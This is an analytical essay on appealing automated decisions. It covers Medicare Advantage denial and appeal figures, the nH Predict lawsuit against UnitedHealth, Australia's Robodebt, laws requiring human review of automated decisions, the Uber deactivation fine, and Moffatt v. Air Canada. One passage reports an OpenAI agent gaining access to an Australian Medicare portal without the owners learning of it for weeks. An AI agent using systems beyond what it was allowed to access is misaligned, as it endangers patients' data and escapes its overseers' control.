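Under Medicare Advantage, patients usually bear the loss when an insurer refuses care. Insurers require *prior authorization* for many services, which means they must agree to pay before the care begins, so a refusal takes effect immediately. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by the inspector general on care after a hospital stay. An initial refusal delayed this care by five to six days on average, and many patients also owe a share of the hospital's daily charge while they wait. Patients won 95% of their appeals against refusals of a place in a skilled nursing facility.

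These figures allow a rough comparison. If 100 such appeals take six days each, the 95 patients who win will wait a total of 570 days for care they were entitled to. If the insurer had to pay for care until each appeal ended, it would pay for 30 days of care for the five patients who lose. More people with weak cases would probably appeal to get the extra days of care, but the number of unnecessary days would have to grow nineteenfold to reach 570. An insurer can also absorb the cost of a few unnecessary days more easily than someone recovering from a broken leg can make up for missed therapy.

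The wait also affects who can afford to appeal. Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a Medicare Advantage plan from a UnitedHealth affiliate, entered the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. The plan later stopped covering the care that followed. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that people appealed on his behalf and that the plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. Families with savings can pay for care during an appeal and hope to recover the money, but others may have to take the patient home before anyone rules on it.

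Some decisions have to take effect before an appeal is heard. A platform can't let a courier it suspects of assault keep visiting customers' homes while it investigates. In such cases the appeal has to be fast, and whoever handles it should not gain from delay. An insurer that keeps the money during an appeal has a reason to be slow, which the law can counter by setting deadlines or making the insurer pay interest.

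### What the appeal figures show

US insurers must now justify their denials and publish their approval and denial rates (Advisory Board, 2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed the first figures published under this requirement, which cover 2025. It had earlier analysed a fuller set of figures for 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (KFF, 2026).

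| Medicare Advantage | All insurers, all requests, 2024 | Six largest insurers, standard requests, 2025 | Skilled nursing facilities, inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not published | 18% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 67% | 95% |

The change from 7.7% to 12% does not show that insurers became stricter. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The fall in successful appeals is uncertain for similar reasons. The rules for the 2025 figures also let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of its denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

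Differences between insurers are easier to interpret, because the figures cover the same year and the insurers follow the same rules. In 2024, members appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser reversed 51% of the denials that members appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%. Patients' medical needs alone are unlikely to explain such large differences. How easy it is to appeal and how readily an insurer reverses its denials probably matter too.

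None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not, so neither the 67% nor the 95% can be used as an error rate for AI. KFF found that the median insurer took about a day to answer a standard request in 2025, and thinks this partly reflects the growing use of AI and electronic systems. That is a reasonable guess about speed, but it does not show whether software recommended the refusals.

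The European Union's Digital Services Act would make such a separation easier. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means. The user can then complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The Act covers notice, reasons and access to a person better than the Medicare rules do, but its final step is weak. Users can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, but its decision does not bind the platform, so a user can win there and still not get the account back. The required disclosure also covers more than AI, since "automated means" includes software that only matches a file against a list.

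### The denials nobody appealed

A reversal rate describes only the decisions that people appealed. Suppose that an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80. The reversal rate is 80%, but nobody has reviewed the other 900 refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if those 900 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

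The truth could be close to either end. Perhaps patients appeal when their doctor tells them the refusal is clearly wrong, so the strong cases are already among the 100. Or perhaps the people who don't appeal are the sickest, or never understood the letter, and their cases are just as strong. Psyche's example of wealthy parents who contest deservedly low grades suggests a third possibility, that the people who complain are those most able to do so.

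Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these refusals and won about 380,000 of the appeals. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

Even this range assumes that appeals reach the right answer. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, so the original refusal was correct given the information available. An insurer may also approve a request to keep the case from going to the independent reviewer, because losing there lowers its plans' quality rating. In both cases, the reversal makes the insurer's original judgment look worse than it was. On the other hand, some patients lose appeals they should have won.

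A random audit can narrow the range considerably. The share of wrong refusals is

*(successful appeals + unappealed refusals × share of those that were wrong) ÷ all refusals.*

The only unknown is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, and a sample can estimate it. Suppose independent doctors examine 90 of the 900 unappealed refusals, chosen at random, and find that 27 (30%) were wrong. The 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, so between 21% and 39% of the unappealed refusals were probably wrong. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives a total of 269 to 431 mistakes. The sample narrows the range for the share of all refusals that were wrong from 8–98% to 27–43%, and the doctors review fewer cases than the insurer did on appeal.

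The sample size needed barely depends on the number of refusals. About 100 randomly chosen cases would give the same nine-point margin of error for all 3.6 million unappealed refusals in 2024, and 400 would halve it, so cost is a poor reason not to audit at all. Comparing insurers, or refusals that involved an AI tool with refusals that did not, would require more cases because each group needs its own sample.

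An audit that only rereads the insurer's file can still miss mistakes. The courier's file records the missing meal but not the police barrier, so an auditor who read only that file would find the suspension justified. Auditors therefore have to contact the affected people and ask what they would have said. They should judge each case without knowing whether software recommended the refusal. If they find that an insurer wrongly refused someone's care, recording the mistake without reversing the refusal would be indefensible.

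### nH Predict in court

Lokken's estate is among the plaintiffs in the best-known lawsuit over AI and denied care. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will need a nursing facility and where she will go afterwards. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, owns the tool.

The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of the review by doctors and clinical staff that its insurance contracts promise. As Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the tool overrode physicians and ended care too early, so families had to pay for care themselves. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) adds the claim, on behalf of members in general, that they paid too much for their plans because they did not get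 the promised review.

UnitedHealth denies this. It describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps staff arrange a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse it. UnitedHealth says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the tool. It also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of prior authorization in May 2023. The tool is now used only in reviews of patients already in a facility, so KFF's figures on prior authorization provide little information about it.

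Both accounts could be partly true. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, but says they choose the final date using their clinical judgment. A doctor who never sees the prediction can refuse care only to patients whose cases come up for review. If the tool leads coordinators to question some stays earlier or more often, it can affect who loses coverage even if doctors make every refusal. The court has not decided whether this happened.

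The public evidence that nH Predict raised UnitedHealth's denial rate is suggestive at best. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, cited an October 2024 Senate investigation. The investigation found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the tool together, so the increase could have come from naviHealth's staff and policies rather than its software.

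The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to obtain the record. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, but the court did not order UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions until March 2026. The order also covers how UnitedHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether they were free to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, because the court was not persuaded that these are relevant to a breach-of-contract claim.

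That claim is much narrower than the original complaint. The court dismissed most of the other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would make the decisions, not whether any patient was entitled to more care. The plaintiffs could therefore win or lose without the court deciding whether any refusal was medically wrong.

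A decision is some way off. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The judge also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose further extensions. The earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and had set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's stay in hospital.

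### Correcting a case and correcting a rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can win appeals while the system that wronged them stays the same. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and how much they could receive depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. From 2015, the government compared the two sets of figures. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the welfare department spread the employer's total evenly over the period and demanded that the person repay any apparent excess.

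Suppose a student earns $13,000 in ten fortnights of work and claims benefits only for the other 16 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, she appears to have received $175 too much in each of the 16 fortnights. The department bills her for $2,800, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

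To get rid of the bill, she has to show when she earned the money. The department used to ask employers for pay records in such cases. Under Robodebt it shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who were least able to find the evidence. Some needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. If recipients could not find the payslips, or never saw the letter, the averaged figure stood.

Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt only when the government took her tax refund, because its letters had gone to an old address. By then the decision had taken effect, so she had to recover the money instead of refusing to pay it.

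Some recipients took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where members ruled from early 2017 that averaging could not prove that a person owed anything. The department followed these rulings for the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not contest the rulings at the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions. The first level does not normally publish its decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that tribunal members had already rejected the method.

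At first, court challenges ended the same way. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government dropped her debt, so the court had no dispute to decide. Amato's case did end in a ruling. The government conceded it in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. In May 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million that it had collected on 470,000 debts. A class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021, added A$112 million. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

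Each ruling that cancelled one person's debt left the averaging rule in place for everyone else. Ending the averaging also protected people who had never appealed, including those who paid because they trusted the letter. An organisation can be very good at correcting individual cases and still have reasons to keep a faulty rule. If one recipient in ten appeals, the organisation gives up less money by losing every appeal than by no longer collecting from the other nine.

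A successful appeal may reveal a bad rule, or only a fact that was missing in one case. The courier was suspended because the platform didn't know the police had closed the street, and a rule that suspends people after suspicious complaints may otherwise be sensible. The student's bill was wrong because the method doesn't work for anyone with uneven earnings. Whoever decides an appeal should record why the original decision failed and check whether the same reason applies to other people. The street closure may have affected other couriers too, so the dispatcher could look for those who got complaints there the same evening and restore their accounts without waiting for them to appeal.

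A department can't abandon a rule every time it loses an appeal, since tribunal members make mistakes and disagree. But if it keeps losing for the same reason, it should have to get a ruling from a higher court or tribunal or stop using the rule, and it should publish the decisions in the meantime. Someone outside the team that runs the tool needs the power to enforce these requirements, because the team has its own targets to meet.

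This history partly supports Huq's preference for improving a tool over correcting it case by case. Robodebt ran for years despite individual rulings, and a right to a well-calibrated decision would have addressed the method directly. But the people who appealed also kept producing evidence that the method was unsound. Without them, a claim under that right would have had less evidence behind it, and perhaps nobody would have brought one.

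### People who never used the agent

People who received Robodebt notices knew which department was demanding money, but someone affected by another person's AI agent may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a workplace agent that changes a shared record. The colleague who relied on the record sees only that it has changed.

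Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They looked for the parts of a system that would let people question and repair what an agent did.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| A record of what it did | 37 | 23 |
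| Effects on people other than the user | 30 | 15 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

Developers and researchers often recognise that agents affect outsiders, but they seldom explain what those outsiders can do about it. Only one work clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than a working agent.

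For their audit, Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in detail instead of taking a representative sample, and only one person did the main coding. Many of the research papers had no reason to discuss complaints. Companies may have procedures that they don't describe in such documents, so the counts cannot show how many agents lack a route to appeal. Still, a procedure that the public can't find is of little use to someone who never signed up for the product.

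Deployers could make the earlier steps possible by having agents identify themselves. A message or changed record could carry the responsible organisation's name, a reference number for the action and an address for complaints. Shi and DiFranzo want the same identifier to follow an action across the systems it touches, so that a complaint about a changed record can be traced to the cause of the change. They also warn that detailed logs can become a form of surveillance, and propose giving each party only the part of the logs it needs.

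It would be impossible to notify everyone an agent affects. For example, an agent that books the last table in a restaurant affects anyone who wanted it later. A workable duty to notify might cover identifiable people whose own money, bookings, records or confidential information the agent has changed or disclosed. This would include the colleague whose manuscript the mail agent leaked, but not the people who missed out on the table.

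Even this duty depends on the deployer noticing what its agent did. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

Those twelve weeks contain two delays. OpenAI didn't know until August, so only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the portal's operators, could have shortened the first. The government heard 10 to 40 days after that, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A legal deadline for notifying the owner of an affected system could shorten this second delay. The dates alone don't show that the agent exposed anyone's records. But if it did, the patients could not have asked for an explanation or watched for misuse of their data until the government knew and told them.

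## When the law requires a human decision or a human review

Some laws set deployers a deadline for notifying people. Stricter laws require a person to make the decision, or to review it if the affected person asks. The rules below all impose some form of these stricter requirements, but they differ in how much automation triggers the duty, what the decision-maker or reviewer must do, what the affected person can demand, and who enforces the rule.

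| Rules | Decisions covered | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same | Already in force |
| EU: AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as hiring, dismissal, credit and public benefits | December 2027 |
| Italy: Legislative Decree 179, Article 41 | Hiring, appraisal, discipline and dismissal | October 2026 |
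| California: rules on automated decision technology | Employment, housing, education, finance and health care | January 2027 |
| California: SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | July 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Employment, housing, education, finance, insurance, health care and public services | January 2027 |

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the product rules to 2 August 2028.

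### How much automation triggers the duty

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects. The ban does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

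*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, equates "solely automated" decisions with those made without meaningful human intervention. Under this reading, a clerk's signature alone does not exempt a decision from the ban on solely automated decisions. If it did, deployers could easily avoid the ban.

A score can count as the decision even when another organisation makes the final choice. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time.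 If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman could not have got an explanation from either organisation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

The ruling doesn't settle how strong the reliance has to be. Frequent agreement with the tool is the obvious evidence of strong reliance, but it is hard to interpret, as with the Spanish police and VioGén. Many public bodies use scores only to choose whom to investigate. In its advice to the government, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted this without a special law on two conditions. The body must deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and a person must then properly assess whether any consequences should follow.

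The United Kingdom kept the word "solely" but now lets companies leave most significant decisions to software alone, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. The country's data protection provisions are now all in force, according to *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK privacy regulator. Something like the old ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In Britain, the courier would therefore normally lose the account first and ask for a person afterwards, whereas Article 22 requires the person first unless an exception applies.

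The British rule suits a refused loan better than a dismissal, because a dismissal is harder to undo. The EU may move in the same direction. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a November 2025 European Commission proposal to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions for automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could use software alone even where a person could have made the decision.

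The American laws use different thresholds. SB 947, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker and adds a duty for those that rely on it primarily, as the National Law Review explains. California's separate rules on automated decision technology cover tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has the lowest threshold, applying when a tool's output materially influences a decision. This means the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring someone.

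Under the AI Act, the duty depends mainly on what a tool is for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the Act does not define "agent". An agent that screens job applications is a high-risk system, while a similarly built agent that answers customers' questions usually isn't.

#### One dismissal

Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores its employees on attendance and output. The software recommends dismissing a woman with nine recorded absences in two months. She was at work on six of those days, but the badge reader at her entrance was broken.

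The company could handle the recommendation in three ways. The software could send the dismissal letter itself. A manager could confirm the recommendation in ten seconds. Or the manager could look into her case and dismiss her mainly because of two safety complaints, though he would not have done so without the score.

| Rules | Software sends the letter | Manager confirms in ten seconds | Manager investigates; score tips the balance |
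|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Banned, unless an exception applies | Probably the same | Probably not covered |
| UK | Allowed with safeguards | Probably the same | Probably not covered |
| Italy | Void | Void, unless his decision was independent | Valid |
| California, SB 947 | Banned | Banned, unless he corroborated the recommendation | No duty to corroborate |
| Colorado | Allowed, with notice and a limited right to review | The same | The same |

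Read literally, "solely" covers only the first version, "primarily" covers the first two, and "materially influence" covers all three. Colorado's law has the widest trigger but imposes the weakest duty, since it forbids none of these dismissals. In Britain, the answer could also depend on why she was absent. If the record showed that she had been ill, it would contain health data, and the stricter rule would apply.

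### What the person has to do

The manager in the second version is a person, and he made the final choice. Whether he has done enough depends on what each law requires of him.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. The earlier draft also required assessors to have real authority to overrule the result and to use that authority when necessary. A manager who followed this guidance would have had to look beyond the attendance record, and the woman's supervisor could have told him she had been there.

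SB 947 requires less. A person must "corroborate" the recommendation, and the National Law Review notes that he may use the same data the software used. If the manager rereads the badge records, he will find nine absences and corroborate the mistake. He may instead use other material, such as her personnel file or work product. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that the employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. That rule helps a reviewer who has discovered that the badge reader is broken, but the duty to corroborate doesn't require him to look for the fault.

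Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An early bill analysis from the California Legislature describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation" even when software only assisted a decision, and a ban on using customer ratings as the main input. In a later analysis from the Legislature, the investigation was required only when the employer relied primarily on the software. The final law requires corroboration instead. Legislators had a reason to compromise, because Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, as Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts.

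Colorado has a much better definition of review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to assess it, must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced it. But review is required only after an adverse decision, if the affected person asks for it, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company could argue that reviewing thousands of low-value decisions isn't reasonable, and these may be the ones it has automated most heavily. California's rules on automated decision technology similarly require a reviewer to understand the output, consider other relevant information and be able to change the result.

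Italy's decree requires an "effective and independent" human decision, and Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) reports that employees can't waive this requirement. This is sensible because someone who needs the job can't easily refuse consent. However, the decree exempts applicant screening, even when it rules someone out. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to applicants.

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to decide each case. A recruitment tool that rejects applicants by itself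 while an overseer watches the totals might satisfy both articles, but its deployer could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14's requirements are less clear for AI agents that take many steps without asking for approval. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents, and the technical standards for oversight were unfinished. They argue that any adequate standard will have to address the steps that nobody approves, and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. This amounts to a ban on some agents, but until there is guidance, deployers will have to work out for themselves which agents it covers.

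### What the affected person can demand

The woman at the warehouse can correct the record only if she knows which record counted against her. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment, citing trade secrecy.

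The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not use either one. Telling someone how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

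The woman could learn that nine absences led to the recommendation and that three would not have, so she would know what to dispute. The right to this information wouldn't help her if the manager had genuinely made his own decision, because it covers only automated decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a person made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027. Italian employees can already ask why a decision was made, how far AI contributed to it, and what the main parameters were.

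Deployers in Colorado have 30 days after an adverse decision to describe it and the tool's role in plain language. The woman could be without wages for a month before she gets this description, although the company must also have posted a general notice that it uses such tools. She can then ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data, but not a prediction or a score. She could therefore have her recorded absences corrected from nine to three and still need the review to get anyone to reconsider the dismissal. Under SB 947, the notice comes with the dismissal and names a person to contact, and she can ask for a description of the data the tool used. This is much more useful to someone losing her income, but she gets it only if her employer admits that it relied primarily on the software.

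People also have to know about a right before they can claim it. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. This is a stronger objection to the British approach than to a ban, because a ban also protects people who have never heard of it.

### Who enforces the duty

#### Uber and the French drivers

The Dutch privacy regulator enforced Article 22 against Uber with a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. It decided on the fine on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's privacy regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

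According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the Dutch regulator fined Uber over temporary deactivations of drivers for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them. It considered the effect on drivers significant because a blocked driver can't earn anything on the platform. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers adequately.

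Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that a person reviewed each case before a suspected fraudster permanently lost an account. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) paraphrases Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. This would imply that it once did, but a paraphrase is weak evidence against Uber's denial.

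Even if Uber wins on permanent deactivations, the temporary ones would still be in dispute. That dispute would depend on whether losing a few days' income is a significant enough effect, which it surely can be for someone who lives on that income.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes the fraud suspensions. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion.

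Uber has appealed, and it is still contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million that came from the same French complaint. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Large fines are also rare, since the Dutch regulator imposed any fine in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. The decision should still worry other platforms, but the drivers waited six years for it and the fine doesn't compensate them.

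The same drivers would get little help from the new American employment laws. SB 947 exempts gig workers, although earlier versions explicitly covered "deactivation". Colorado's law covers work only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. California's rules on automated decision technology extend to independent contractors, so they may give these drivers some protection.

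#### Penalties elsewhere

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new duties, so affected people can't sue under the law. Until 2030, a company that can fix a violation usually has 60 days to do so before any enforcement action begins. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the law replaced a stricter 2024 law and dropped the earlier law's duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, although older discrimination laws still apply.

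A federal court order of 27 April 2026 postpones enforcement further. It was issued in a lawsuit challenging the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. The order bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The plaintiff can make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations. If Colorado adopts them on its deadline of 1 January 2027, the request could come as late as 29 January, and the ruling would come later. The law would be in force throughout, but a company that violated it in January might never be penalized under it.

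SB 947 relies mainly on California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce it. Workers can sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, but according to the National Law Review, they can't recover lost wages for a violation. The penalty is $500. Suppose a proper review takes $60 of a manager's time, and a company that skips it has a 5% chance of getting caught. Skipping the review would cost the company an average of $25 in penalties, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. The deterrent is probably stronger than this, since courts can add lawyers' fees and punitive damages, and CDF Labor Law reports that the commissioner can seek remedies such as reinstatement.

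Italy makes the dismissal itself void. If a void dismissal leaves an employer owing $20,000 in back pay, the same 5% chance costs it an average of $1,000, and the $60 review becomes cheaper. The worker also has a strong reason to bring the case herself. This remedy is simpler than a large fine, and for a dismissal it is also better because it goes to the person who lost the job.

### Whether the duty buys only a signature

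Critics can say that these laws will produce only a signature. Green found that policies on human oversight rarely cited evidence that it works, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The word "solely" in Article 22 even encourages token reviews, because the article and the rights it grants no longer apply once a manager appears to have made the decision. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that several respondents to the Dutch consultation thought meaningful intervention was impossible when an algorithm used incomprehensible data and processes.

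However, a court doesn't have to accept the signature. In an earlier case, a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange demanded information about dismissals that Uber said its staff had reviewed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that review little more than symbolic. *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency* reports that a judge later fined the company for failing to disclose what the court had ordered.

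Regulators can also ask for proof of human intervention before anyone sues. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, acknowledged that the regulator had raised concerns that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection by its tools, or that the office could not yet show that it did. In a letter about such tools, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) set the condition that significant consequences may begin only after that intervention.

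Much of what a reviewer needs leaves evidence that an auditor can check. The ICO's toolkit recommends that organisations log each time a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons, and that reviewers be independent and have manageable caseloads. If a reviewer signs off 200 deactivations in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and an auditor can tell that this is too little without knowing what she was thinking. The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers feed misleading information into the process to see whether the reviewer's input makes a difference.

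Some of this evidence is ambiguous. A log with few overrides proves little, as does a high rate of agreement, and a company can train its managers to write convincing notes. Tests with a known answer are better evidence, but the ICO only offers them as an option.

Evidence from outside the tool's own data is harder to fake. If the warehouse manager had had to record one relevant fact that the software didn't have, and where he got it, he would probably have phoned the woman or her supervisor. He could have invented the call, but the person he named could have denied it. This requirement also answers part of the objection about incomprehensible algorithms, because he didn't need to understand how the score worked to find out that she was in the building.

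The charge is therefore largely right about SB 947, which lets a reviewer check the software against its own data. It is much weaker against a law that requires authority, competence and fresh evidence, as long as someone audits compliance. Gathering fresh evidence takes time, however, so such a law suits a warehouse that dismisses a few people a month but could not work for each of the dozens of messages a mail agent handles in an hour.

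## Which firm, vendor or employee bears the consequences

Even a careful reviewer will miss some mistakes, and when a missed mistake does harm, somebody has to bear the loss. The person harmed usually turns first to the firm that used the tool, because they know which airline, bank or employer they were dealing with. That firm may then blame the vendor that supplied the tool or the employee assigned to monitor it.

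### The firm that used the tool

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, and linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied within a week, but Air Canada would not refund the difference.

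In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

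The holding is limited to negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and had misled the customer, who reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and it awarded C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not settle whether a company would be liable if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave a wrong answer. Air Canada also said that its terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could protect a company. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

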